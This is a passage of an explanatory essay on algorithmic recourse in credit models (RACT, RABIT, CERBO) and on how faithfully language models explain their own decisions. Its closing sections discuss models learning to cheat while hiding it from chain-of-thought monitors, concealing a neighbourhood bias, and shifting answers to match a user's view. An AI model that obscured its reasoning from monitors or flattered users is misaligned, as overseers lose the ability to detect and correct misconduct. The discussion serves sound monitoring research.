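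The second stage provides the guarantee. Ross and colleagues apply the recommended change to people held out from training and calculate their new scores. They then set the approval threshold low enough that nearly all of these people pass, with a margin for sampling error. In their tests, they guaranteed that at least 95% of new people would be approved or have recourse, with at most a 5% probability that the guarantee would fail. People who are approved outright count towards the 95%, so a model that approves everyone would meet the guarantee. The guarantee is therefore useful only if the bank also maximises accuracy.

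They compared networks trained with λ = 0.8 and with λ = 0, which is ordinary training, before applying the guarantee.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Refused people with recourse |
|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 83.0% → 78.7% | 21% → 50% |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 66.7% → 56.5% | 58% → 100% |
| Bail (reoffending) | 64.3% → 62.9% | 32% → 100% |
| German credit | 60.0% → 52.7% | 80% → 86% |

Ross and colleagues say recourse improved without a noticeable loss of accuracy, but accuracy on COMPAS fell by ten points. The precision and recall they report imply that the share of people to whom the COMPAS network gave the favourable result rose from about 72% to about 98%. Giving it to everybody would have been about 56% accurate, nearly the same as the trained network. The recourse rate of 100% therefore covers only the 2% or so of people whom the network still turned down. The income data are better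 evidence for the method, because the share of favourable results hardly changed there while the recourse rate more than doubled.

On the income data, imposing the guarantee lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.70 to 0.40 for the ordinary network and from 0.64 to 0.53 for the network trained for recourse. The score hardly changed on the other three datasets.

### Trees that leave a branch open

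Decision trees can't be trained by following a gradient, so they need another method. Kanamori, Takagi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Decision Trees and Forests with Algorithmic Recourse*, give the example of a loan applicant with an income of $70,000, a college education and two existing loans who wants to buy a new car. One tree approves her if she pays off one of her existing loans, while another approves her only if she changes her education or the purpose of the new loan. If the bank uses the second tree, she has no realistic way to get approved.

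The RACT algorithm minimises the error rate while ensuring that at most a share δ of people are rejected and unable to reach an approving leaf within budget. The budget limits the change to each feature separately. RACT works in two stages.

While growing the tree, it scores every possible test by

share of errors + λ × share of people left without approval or recourse

and picks the lowest. An ordinary tree-growing program sorts customers by each feature and updates its error count as the threshold moves past them. RACT updates a second count in the same pass, of customers who could cross the threshold, so the time it needs grows at the same rate.

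The finished tree may still break the constraint. If it does, RACT changes some refusing leaves into approving ones, choosing those that help the most people per extra error. Suppose 300 of 1,000 past customers have neither approval nor recourse, and the bank allows 100. One leaf holds 25 people who defaulted and 15 who repaid. Approving them all adds 10 errors and gives 100 of the 300 either approval or recourse. Changing another leaf would add 20 errors and help 150 others. The first leaf helps 10 people per error and the second 7.5, so RACT changes the first. That leaves 200 people without approval or recourse, still above the bank's limit, so RACT changes the second leaf too. Now 50 remain, and the two changes have added 30 errors, which lowers accuracy by three percentage points. Choosing the best set of leaves is NP-hard, but there is a limit on how far the errors added by this greedy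 rule can exceed the minimum.

To cover new applicants too, the bank has to aim below its limit. With 10,000 customers, 50 refusing leaves and 95% confidence, the margin in Kanamori and colleagues' formula is about 4.3 percentage points, so a bank that promises 10% must reach 5.7% on its own data. Strictly, the bank should use different customers for relabelling than for growing the tree, since the formula treats the tree's tests as fixed in advance. For random forests, Kanamori and colleagues change only how each tree picks its tests. Relabelling single trees wouldn't guarantee anything about the forest's vote.

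On four datasets, forests trained this way were about as accurate as ordinary ones and let people reverse decisions with smaller changes. On the home credit data, the average change fell from 45 percentiles to 28. More people also had a change that worked when the search allowed for side effects, using causal graphs estimated from the data. On Bail, 54% of people had one, compared with 17% for ordinary forests. A simpler method, training only on features that people can change, did badly on the credit card data, where the model approved everyone.

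### Boosted trees

Boosted ensembles are usually the most accurate tree-based models for tabular data. They add trees one at a time, and each new tree corrects the combined output of the earlier ones. To build such an ensemble for recourse, a program has to calculate, each time it adds a tree, where each refused person would fall across all the trees if she made the best change she could feasibly make.

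*Learning Gradient Boosted Decision Trees with Algorithmic Recourse* (Kanamori, Kobayashi and Takagi, 2025) presents RABIT, a method whose objective is the ordinary loss plus γ times the loss at the best feasible change. RABIT replaces the second term with one that is easier to compute. For the earlier trees, it adds up the lowest leaf value the person can reach in each, which gives a lower bound on her score. For the new tree, it uses a smooth formula that gives more weight to the better leaves she can reach, so a short calculation gives the best values for the tree's leaves. Training takes about as long as usual.

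An optional last stage keeps every tree's tests but refits all the leaf values together, rewarding changes that would get refused people approved. For the resulting model, Kanamori and colleagues prove a bound on how much higher the share of people without recourse can be among new applicants than in the training data.

Hossain and colleagues reran RABIT's code at its published weight but without the last stage. This version lowered accuracy by 0.1 to 0.6 points on four datasets. The recourse ratio, the share of all people who are either approved or have recourse, rose from 54% to 83% on FICO and from 37% to 64% on Bail.

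However, its floor is very pessimistic. Doing nothing is always within the budget, so the floor can never be higher than the person's present score, which for a refused person is too low for approval. The training program therefore can't distinguish refused people who have recourse from those who don't. RABIT also checks each feature against the budget separately, and its developers left total budgets for future work. Finally, the bank can only set γ, a fixed penalty weight that may never yield the rate it wants.

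### How CERBO certifies a change

CERBO takes a requested recourse rate and a total budget instead of a weight. It grows trees the same way RABIT does but trains each tree against a different target.

CERBO tracks how much of her budget a person has used as she moves down a tree. Suppose a tree first tests whether income is at least 4.3. The applicant can pass by earning $3,000 more, which leaves $2,000 of her $5,000. If the next test is whether debt is at most 1.7, she can't pass, because that would take another $3,000. Checking each feature separately would miss this, since each change alone fits within $5,000. If the next test is instead whether income is at least 4.4, she uses $4,000 in total, not $7,000, because the larger raise includes the smaller one. For every possible new test, CERBO determines who can reach only the left branch, only the right, or both, and uses these groups to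 choose the test and the leaf values.

CERBO also commits each person to one branch of every tree. Her box is the set of profiles that fit all her commitments so far, and her credit is a lower bound on the scores of the profiles in the box that she can attain.

| Tree | Test | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Income at least 4.3 | +2 | −1 |
| Second | Debt at most 1.7 | +1 | −1 |

The applicant fails both tests and scores −2. Her budget is enough to pass either test but not both. RABIT's floor adds the worst leaf of each tree and gives −2, which doesn't show whether she can be approved. CERBO commits her to an income of at least 4.3 in the first tree, so her credit is 2 and she has $2,000 left. In the second tree she can reach only the failing leaf, so her credit falls to 2 − 1 = 1. A positive credit certifies that the model will approve her if she raises her income to 4.3 and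 changes nothing else. In larger trees, CERBO commits to a side of the first test and adds the lowest leaf value she could still end up with on that side.

When the next tree grows, its recourse term starts from these credits. CERBO also replaces RABIT's smooth formula, which could make leaf values grow without limit, with an average. At a weight of 0.2, RABIT failed in 13 training runs on German credit data. If a person can reach leaves worth −1 and +2, CERBO uses their average, 0.5. This can't overstate what she can achieve, because the better leaf is always worth at least the average.

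**The weight.** After each tree, CERBO counts the refused people in the training data with a positive credit and adjusts the weight:

new γ = old γ × exp(0.5 × (requested rate − certified rate))

If the bank asks for 70% to have certificates but only 50% do, the weight rises by about 10%. If 80% do, it falls by about 5%. The weight is a dual variable updated by multiplication, which works because the certified rate is known exactly after every tree.

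The share of refused people who have a verified change in the training data may not hold for new applicants. The bank trains one model for each of several requested rates and tests them all on people whose records it did not use in training. For each model, it counts how many of the refused people have a verified change and computes a lower confidence limit for the true rate. It releases the most accurate model whose limit is at least the promised rate. Because the bank tests several models, each limit has to be stricter. With nine models, 400 refused people for each and an overall failure risk of 10%, just over 75% of the refused people in the sample must have a verified change to support a promise of 70%.

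The certificates miss some people who have recourse. Hossain and colleagues used an exact solver to check a sample of refused people and found that 79% had recourse under CERBO's models. The certificates covered 57% of the sample, and an ordinary search covered 77%. The search is therefore the better tool for advising people, while the certificates are useful because they can be used during training.

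### CERBO against RABIT

In the main comparison, Hossain and colleagues used RABIT's data, code and per-feature budget. For both methods, they chose the setting that gave the most recourse while staying within one point of ordinary accuracy on validation data. Each cell gives accuracy, then the recourse ratio.

| Dataset | Ordinary boosting | RABIT | CERBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICO (home credit) | 73.4% / 54% | 72.7% / 90% | 72.8% / 99% |
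| COMPAS (reoffending) | 68.4% / 83% | 68.1% / 97% | 68.0% / 99% |
| Bail (reoffending) | 70.7% / 37% | 70.2% / 64% | 70.2% / 77% |

The ratio includes people who are already approved, so it is higher than the recourse rate among the refused. If a model approves half of all applicants, a ratio of 90% means that 80% of the refused have recourse, and a ratio of 99% means that 98% do. Hossain and colleagues leave out their most striking figure, 99.9% on the income data, because RABIT's cost formula assigns almost no cost to a tiny capital gain.

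RABIT's last stage, which refits the leaves, narrows the gap and can reverse it. On Bail, RABIT with this stage reached a ratio of 87% at an accuracy of 70.0%, better than plain CERBO. CERBO reached 96% when the same stage was added.

On the Bail dataset, the boosting program that all the methods share is about 70% accurate, while a tuned model from scikit-learn, a widely used library, reaches 85%. A better configuration of the shared program reached only 73%. The comparison between the methods is fair, but an agency that used CERBO on such data would lose far more than half a point of accuracy compared with the best available model. On the other datasets, the shared program's accuracy is within about a point of scikit-learn's.

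CERBO's lead is larger with a total budget of 10 percentiles. This table shows the recourse rate among refused people when each method is allowed to lose half a point of accuracy.

| Dataset | RABIT | CERBO |
|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 27% | 47% |
| Bail | 21% | 36% |
| Credit card default | 37% | 63% |
| FICO | 61% | 87% |

RABIT wasn't designed for total budgets, so some advantage for CERBO is expected. RABIT can be the better choice if the bank will accept no loss of accuracy. Under that condition, RABIT reached 48% on FICO and CERBO only 8%.

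Hossain and colleagues also simulated the whole procedure, including calibration, on six datasets with two budgets each. CERBO could guarantee recourse to 70% of refused people in 11 of the 12 settings, and RABIT in 2. A setting counted if a suitable model existed in at least half of the simulated releases. These counts use a search to find people's changes; with CERBO's certificates alone, CERBO's count falls to 9 and RABIT's stays at 2. In settings where both methods could give a guarantee, the typical loss of accuracy was 0.17 points for CERBO and 0.66 for RABIT. CERBO's guarantees failed in 0.4% of simulated releases, and in 9% in the worst setting, which is within the 10% allowed.

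All of this comes from a preprint by CERBO's developers, and nobody else has tested the method yet. They reproduced RABIT's published accuracy and recourse to within a percentage point, which suggests that they ran RABIT properly. They also report that CERBO loses recourse by committing early to one direction when the outcome depends on small changes to many features at once. The method assumes that each feature has its own cost and that changing one doesn't alter another, so it can't represent an applicant who has to borrow in order to move for a better job. A certificate can also rely on changes that make little sense if the list of permitted actions includes them. On the income data, with RABIT's list, many of the successful changes consisted of working fewer hours, waiting five years or having less education.

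### Loans that end in default

Making a bank's refusals easier to reverse can lead to bad loans. One way this can happen is that the model may approve more people outright. The COMPAS network did this, and the share of people it classified as low-risk who really were low-risk fell from 66% to 56%. Hossain and colleagues tested whether approving more people would explain CERBO's results by lowering the approval threshold for ordinary and RABIT models by various amounts. CERBO still offered more recourse for the same loss of accuracy in 11 of 12 settings.

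The second way, in which people follow the advice, get the loan and default, is harder to rule out. Suppose a bank refuses 600 people, 70% of them have recourse, and half of those 420 act on it. If they open a savings account and their chance of repaying stays at 60%, 84 of the 210 new borrowers will default. If they pay off debts and their chance rises to 90%, 21 will. The accuracy figures above can't distinguish these cases because they are based on data from before people acted. Ross and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and Hossain and colleagues list it among CERBO's limits.

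As with other gaming, the remedy is to permit only actions that improve repayment. Kanamori, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Recourse for Long-Term Improvement*, look for such actions with bandit methods, which try different recommendations and shift towards those that turn out well. They report assigning actions aimed at real improvement to more people than existing methods do. For a lender, each trial is a real loan that can take years to repay, so learning would be slow and would harm some borrowers. Still, the objection seems too strong as a case against recourse in general. Fifteen of the 42 people whom Kothari and colleagues' lender shuts out would have repaid, and without recourse the lender never finds out who they are.

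### Equal rates and unequal burdens

A guaranteed recourse rate applies to all refused applicants taken together. Suppose the bank's 600 refused applicants include one group of 400, in which 90% have recourse, and another of 200, in which 30% do. The overall rate is 70%, so the bank has met its guarantee despite the gap between the groups.

The bank could instead require 70% in each group and give each group its own weight during training. Hossain and colleagues point out that guaranteeing such rates requires calibration data from every group, which is harder when groups are small. To guarantee 70% with 95% confidence, the bank needs about 74% in a sample of 400 refused people but about 82% in a sample of 60. It also has to know each person's group, at least in the sample.

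Even when the rates are equal, the effort required can differ. An applicant with an income of $20,000 and a debt of $6,700 has almost the same score as the one with $40,000 and $20,000. Both need a raise of $10,000, which is 50% of the first salary and 25% of the second. If they reduce their debt instead, both have to repay about $6,700, which is everything the poorer woman owes. Since the comparison depends on how effort is measured, a bank that claims to treat groups equally should report the rate and the typical effort for each group, using more than one measure of effort.

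### Advice that suits the bank

A bank that trains a model for recourse decides what people will have to do to get a loan. It could list "buy our payment insurance" as a permitted action, and training would then tend to produce a model more likely to approve people who buy it. The recourse rate would rise, and every certificate would still be true. Even without a product to sell, a bank may prefer advice that keeps a person busy improving her finances over an explanation that would help her challenge the refusal.

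This is a stronger objection to recourse training than to post hoc counterfactuals, where the bank only chooses among changes that an existing model accepts. Having an outsider set the list of actions partly answers it, and the same measure helps against other ways of inflating the recourse rate. An auditor with the reachable set can see every change that would have worked and check whether the bank recommended an expensive one that was profitable for the bank. The bank must still give applicants the explanation they need to contest a refusal.

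### More successful applicants than places

If all 420 people with recourse follow their advice but the bank can fund only 100 more loans, 320 of them will make the changes and still not get a loan. CERBO's guarantee doesn't cover this competition because it depends on future applicants resembling the calibration sample, and they won't if hundreds of them have just changed their finances on the bank's advice.

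A bank partly chooses its own limit on lending, since it can usually lend more if the new applicants are good risks. It could also promise that anyone who makes the recommended change within a year will get the loan, whatever model it is using by then. The bank would have to set money aside and would bear the loss if its advice was bad, which gives it a reason to recommend changes that really improve repayment. An employer with two vacancies can't make that promise to forty rejected candidates. It can set them a higher target, as Ceccon and colleagues do, or tell them only what would have got them the job this time, but a high recourse rate would mislead them about their chances.

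## Language models that explain themselves

So far, the bank's models have taken an applicant's details as a row of numbers. A bank could also give a language model the application as text, including a letter about why the applicant needs the money, and ask it whether to approve the loan. Some changed version of the text would have led to a different answer, so counterfactuals still exist. The bank can also ask the language model what would have changed its answer, which it can't do with a random forest.

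### Why text is harder to search

Researchers often measure the distance between two texts by counting how many words or characters they must insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. This count, called edit distance, is a poor guide to meaning. Changing "She has never missed a payment" to "She has often missed a payment" replaces one of six words and reverses the meaning, while changing it to "She has always paid on time" replaces four and keeps the meaning. The main alternative uses a second network to turn each text into a list of numbers and compares the lists. This tracks meaning better, but the result depends on the network.

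A gradient search can't be applied directly to text, because no word lies halfway between "never" and "often". The edited text also has to be grammatical. A misspelling that reverses the model's answer is only an adversarial example, which teaches an applicant nothing. Exact search is impractical because there are too many possible edits. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, a 20-word sentence has about a million versions that replace one word and about 475 billion that replace two. In practice, nobody can prove that an edit to an ordinary letter is the smallest one that changes the model's answer.

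### Asking the model for its own counterfactual

The basic test of a model's own counterfactuals has three steps:

1. The tester gives the model a text and records its answer.
2. The tester asks the model to edit the text as little as possible so that its answer would change.
3. The tester gives the edited text to the same model in a new conversation and checks whether the answer changes as intended.

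Madsen, Chandar and Reddy ran an early version of this test in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024), and their results depended heavily on the model and the dataset. In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025), Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar ran the test on seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The table shows three of the larger ones. Each cell gives validity, then the average share of the text that the valid edits changed. The request in these runs didn't require a small edit.

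| Task | Llama 3.3 70B | Mistral Small 24B | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical decisions about people | 90% / 30% | 84% / 14% | 84% / 23% |
| Predicting income | 67% / 9% | 53% / 5% | 100% / 14% |
| Mood of financial tweets | 88% / 48% | 82% / 34% | 75% / 51% |
| Mood of film reviews | 94% / 42% | 98% / 48% | 99% / 72% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 87% / 38% | 84% / 34% | 23% / 40% |
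| School mathematics | 13% / 5% | 0% / none valid | 6% / 5% |

In one of the mathematics problems, a box weighs 2 pounds. Its weight triples, rises by 2 pounds and then doubles, which gives 16 pounds. A Llama model answered correctly. Asked to revise the problem so that the answer would be 25, it changed the starting weight to 3 pounds, which gives 22. Given the revised problem in a new conversation, it answered 26. A starting weight of 3.5 pounds would have worked.

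Measured validity depends heavily on whether explanations are tested in a new conversation. When the earlier steps stayed in the context, Mistral's validity on mathematics rose from 0% to 86%, probably because the model had access to the number it was supposed to reach. A bank that tested explanations in the original conversation would badly overestimate their validity.

In Dehghanighobadi and colleagues' table, the larger model produced valid counterfactuals more often in 12 of 18 comparisons between a smaller and a larger model from the same company, although they write that smaller models tended to do better. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, also find that size helps. Across the ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models they tested on film reviews and sentence pairs, each doubling in size went with a rise of 12 percentage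 points in the share of edits that changed the model's answer.

Kalyvas and colleagues also compared ways of prompting the model. In one, the model first named the evidence for its answer and then edited that evidence. These edits were smaller and overlapped more with the words that human annotators had marked as important, but they changed the model's answer less often. The explanations therefore look more convincing to a person but describe the model less accurately.

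A single run of the test can mislead too. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model can answer the same text differently on different runs. Suppose a model refuses an application 60% of the time. If it refuses on the first run, an edit that has no effect will still appear to reverse the refusal 40% of the time. The bank should therefore run the original and edited applications many times and compare how often the model refuses each.

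### Large edits that work and small ones that don't

In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) measured how far an edit is from the smallest possible one. They used short descriptions written from small tables. In the income task, for example, each person has one of 80 ages and one of 24 levels of education. They asked each model about all 1,920 combinations to find its exact decision boundary. The other two tasks were predicting house prices and heart disease from four features each.

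To measure distance, they divided each feature's change by that feature's range and averaged the results. Suppose income in the loan example runs from 0 to 10 and debt from 0 to 5. For the refused applicant with income 4 and debt 2, the nearest counterfactual is an income of 5 with the same debt, at a distance of (1/10 + 0)/2 = 0.05. If a model instead suggests an income of 10 and no debt, the distance is (6/10 + 2/5)/2 = 0.5. That counterfactual is valid, but its excess distance is 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45.

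The seven models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7. The researchers asked each model for counterfactuals twice, once without mentioning the size of the edit and once asking for the smallest edit that works.

| Measure | Size not mentioned | Smallest edit requested |
|---|---|---|
| Validity on the income task, average of all models | 97% | 36% |
| Share of edits that were exactly the smallest, all models and tasks | 3% | 15% |
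| Average excess distance of o3's valid edits, by task | 0.16 to 0.50 | 0.01 to 0.02 |

The models often made extreme edits when they weren't asked for small ones. When o3 was asked to change a house description so that it would predict a price above $1.5 million, it chose the largest house in the data 46% of the time. When asked for the smallest edit, the models usually made edits too small to cross the boundary. The low excess distances in the last column cover only the valid edits, about 40% of o3's, and many of those probably came from cases that started close to the boundary.

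Mayne and colleagues looked for the cause of these failures. Unstable answers explain little, because 91% of the invalid edits they rechecked with one model stayed invalid under all 50 rewordings of the question. Poor arithmetic can't explain the failures either, since o3 picked the nearest of four candidates every time in a separate test. They then read 30 of the reasoning texts that a DeepSeek model wrote before answering. The model compared distances correctly but never tried to predict its own answer to the edited description. Telling it to do so raised the share of valid edits only from 21% to 23%. The most likely explanation seems to be that ordinary training does not reward a model for learning how it would answer in another conversation.

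If a valid edit is too large, the bank can still use it to start a search for a smaller one. From income 10 and no debt, it restores the debt to 2 and queries the model again. If the answer is still "approve", it lowers the income step by step and keeps the last value that the model approves. With the loan formula, this ends at an income of 5. The same procedure works on a letter, by undoing one edit at a time, though it doesn't guarantee the smallest edit.

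These models are no longer current, and nobody seems to have published results from the same test on 2026 models. Newer results exist for a different, less demanding test of explanations.

### Predicting a model's other answers

A good explanation should help a reader predict what the model will do with related inputs, a property researchers call counterfactual simulatability. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong et al., 2023) defines two measures of it for language models. A reader sees a question, the model's answer and its explanation, then predicts the model's answers to other questions or says that she can't tell. Precision measures how often her predictions are right, and generality measures how widely the explanation applies beyond the original question. The explanation "I refused because the application was weak" has little generality, because she can't use it to predict anything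 about another applicant.

Related questions vary in how well they test a model's explanation. Suppose a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because a hummingbird weighs 2 grams and a pea weighs 1. Asking it whether a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill is a poor test of that explanation, because the answer depends on what the model has learned about dollar bills.

A reader may also predict well without any explanation. Hong and Roth's *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) therefore had people and language models make predictions both without the explanation and with it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turn this comparison into a score:

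gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If readers are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, the gain is 0.1/0.3 = 33%, so the explanation removes a third of their errors. A negative gain means the explanation misled them.

They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of real cases from seven datasets on topics such as health, income and moral dilemmas. The two cases in a pair usually differed in at most two features. Five other language models acted as readers, and every tested model's explanations helped them, with gains between 11% and 37%. The average gain was 43% for predicting diabetes but only 6% for moral dilemmas.

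Between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five readers to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, a self-driving car could carry on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to carry on, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer, such as Gemini 3 instead of GPT-5. The original explanations were better for all five model families, which the researchers take as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. However, the difference was small. The gap was widest for the GPT-5 family, where the gain was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with the substitutes, so another model could have supplied the reasoning behind roughly nine-tenths of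 the benefit.

These results are compatible with the poor counterfactuals reported in 2025. An explanation that attributes a refusal to high debt can help a reader predict that less debt will improve an applicant's chances, even if the model can't determine how much less she needs. Such an explanation is therefore more useful for understanding a decision than for setting a target for recourse.

### Training for simulatability

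If a program can measure simulatability, it can also train a model to improve it. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, do this for the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Their main experiments add a hint to a question, such as the user's opinion, and proceed as follows:

1. The model answers the question with the hint and without it.
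2. A second language model, the simulator, reads the reasoning from the version with the hint and predicts the answer without it.
3. If the prediction is wrong, the model rewrites its own reasoning to state how the hint affected it. The program tries up to ten times to get a version from which the simulator predicts correctly.
4. Training makes the successful reasoning more likely and the misleading reasoning less likely.

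For one training case, the loss is

−R log p(successful reasoning) − 0.4 R log(1 − p(misleading reasoning))

where p is the model's probability of writing that reasoning and its answer. R is a weight that depends on whether the reasoning helped or harmed the simulator, compared with seeing the answer alone.

In one example, a woman asks whether it was wrong to eat the doughnut her husband was saving, and adds that she thinks it wasn't. The model answers that it was wrong if her opinion is left out of the prompt, but that it wasn't if her opinion is included. Before training, its reasoning justified the second answer by calling the matter minor. After training, the model wrote that the act would normally count as unacceptable but that it was adjusting its answer to her view. Its answer still matched her opinion because the method rewards a model for disclosing an influence, not for resisting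 it.

On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the simulator at first detected only 12% of the cases in which a hint had changed the answer. After training, it detected 87%, with false alarms in under 3% of the other cases. This low false alarm rate shows that the model hadn't learned to attribute every answer to the hint.

Other results use the geometric mean of two rates, the share of influenced answers detected and the share of uninfluenced answers correctly cleared. A simulator that never reports influence scores 0, even if hints rarely matter. Training beat the best prompting method by 25 points on this score for one large model and 35 for another. It also worked for kinds of hints the model hadn't seen in training. Task accuracy usually fell by one or two percentage points.

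Rewriting was important to this success. Without it, the program could only sample several chains of thought and reward the better ones. It took more than ten hours to reach a score it reached in two with rewriting, and the model's reasoning grew from 137 words to 187.

The gains were much smaller outside this setting. The score rose from 34% to 72% for hints in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for hints against one, such as a note marking it as incorrect. Hase and Potts also trained models on ordinary related questions without hints. On two of the five datasets, the reasoning's contribution to the simulator's accuracy rose from 1.5 percentage points to 2.4 and 3. On two others, the simulator improved only because the model's answers became easier to predict, and on the fifth it didn't improve. Training on hints didn't carry over to ordinary questions, or vice versa. The method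 evidently teaches a model to report particular kinds of influence, but there is little sign yet of a general ability to explain itself.

### Language models with a readable structure

A designer can also restrict the language model itself, for example with a concept bottleneck. A model that reads loan letters might use concepts such as "stable job" and "existing debts". This suits a fixed decision with a short list of relevant concepts. It is harder to apply to a model that writes freely, because the list would have to cover almost anything the model might write about.

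Another option is to restrict the connections within the model. Most language models are transformers, networks in which each part receives signals from many others, which makes it hard to trace how the model reaches an answer. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained transformers in which most weights are zero. They then removed parts of each model until only those needed for a simple task, called a circuit, remained. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text about equally well. When the researchers disabled the circuit and left the rest of the model intact, the model did very badly at the task, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

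*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) goes further and tries to explain single weights. It reports success for a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights, far more than in ordinary models. The explainable share of all weights is higher still, but that figure overstates the method's success because it includes zero weights, which need no explanation.

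A model with few connections is easier to read but predicts text less well, and comparing models of equal ability leaves out what was needed to bring the sparse one to that level. The evidence also comes from small models. The 2026 study used one trained on computer code, another trained on simple stories, and an ordinary model with 70 million parameters for comparison. Finding a circuit for a simple task does not come close to explaining why a model refused a loan, and an engineer could read the circuit far more easily than an applicant could.

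The OpenAI researchers also trained sparse models together with "bridges", which translate between each sparse model's internal numbers and those of an existing ordinary model. If this works at scale, a company could keep its capable model and study the more readable sparse one. But the sparse model would be a post hoc approximation of the capable one, like the equations that LIME fits, and the company would have to check how often the two disagree.

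### Whether to reward explanations at all

Companies train reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Many researchers want the chain of thought kept hidden from these graders. If a grader penalises a model for writing that it plans to cheat, the model can improve its score either by not cheating or by cheating without writing about it. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI warned of the second outcome in *Monitoring reasoning models for misbehavior and the risks of promoting obfuscation* (2025).

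Whether a reward has this effect depends on what it measures. Suppose a language model refuses 100 loans, 30 of them because of the applicant's neighbourhood. An approval reward gives one point for each refusal whose reasoning doesn't mention the neighbourhood. A prediction reward gives one point for each refusal where a reader can tell from the reasoning whether a different neighbourhood would have changed the decision.

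| Model | Refusals due to neighbourhood | Reasoning mentions it | Approval reward | Prediction reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30 | 10 | 90 | 80 |
| Hides the influence | 30 | 0 | 100 | 70 |
| Admits the influence | 30 | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Stops using the neighbourhood | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Unlike the approval reward, the prediction reward can distinguish a model whose reasoning omits the neighbourhood's influence from one that has stopped using the neighbourhood, because it compares the reasoning with what the model does when the neighbourhood changes. Hase and Potts use a prediction reward, so the objection to rewarding approved explanations doesn't apply to it directly. But a prediction reward only covers influences that somebody thought to test. A model could learn to include those in its reasoning and leave out the rest, and the poor results for hints against an answer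 show how narrow the improvement can be.

According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, guidelines that OpenAI published on 29 September 2026 advise against showing a model's step-by-step reasoning to automated graders during reinforcement learning. This is meant to keep the reasoning useful to the systems that monitor it for misconduct. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company also measures, during training and before release, how reliably monitors can detect mistakes and unsafe behaviour.

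Companies have broken this rule by accident. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reports that graders could see the chain of thought during some of the training of recent OpenAI models, and that Anthropic has made the same mistake. Redwood mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis, which presents evidence that the exposure didn't damage monitoring. This is reassuring about limited, accidental exposure, but it is much weaker evidence about deliberate, sustained rewards for acceptable reasoning.

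Leaving the reasoning ungraded doesn't make it faithful either. Before Hase and Potts trained their model, its reasoning didn't reveal most of the influence of hints, even though nothing in their experiment had rewarded it for hiding that influence. But ungraded reasoning keeps whatever evidence it contains, while a badly chosen reward can destroy that evidence without anyone noticing. For a company watching a powerful model for misconduct, leaving the reasoning ungraded therefore seems the better choice until somebody shows that training for simulatability also works on influences the training didn't cover.

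A bank, by contrast, mainly needs to explain single decisions to applicants. It could leave the chain of thought ungraded and train the model to write a separate explanation afterwards, rewarding explanations that help predict the model's decisions when the application changes. The same weights produce both texts, so this training might still change the reasoning, and the bank would have to measure how well monitors can use the reasoning before and after training. It should also reserve some kinds of change, such as a different neighbourhood or employer, for testing whether the explanations help predict the model's decisions.
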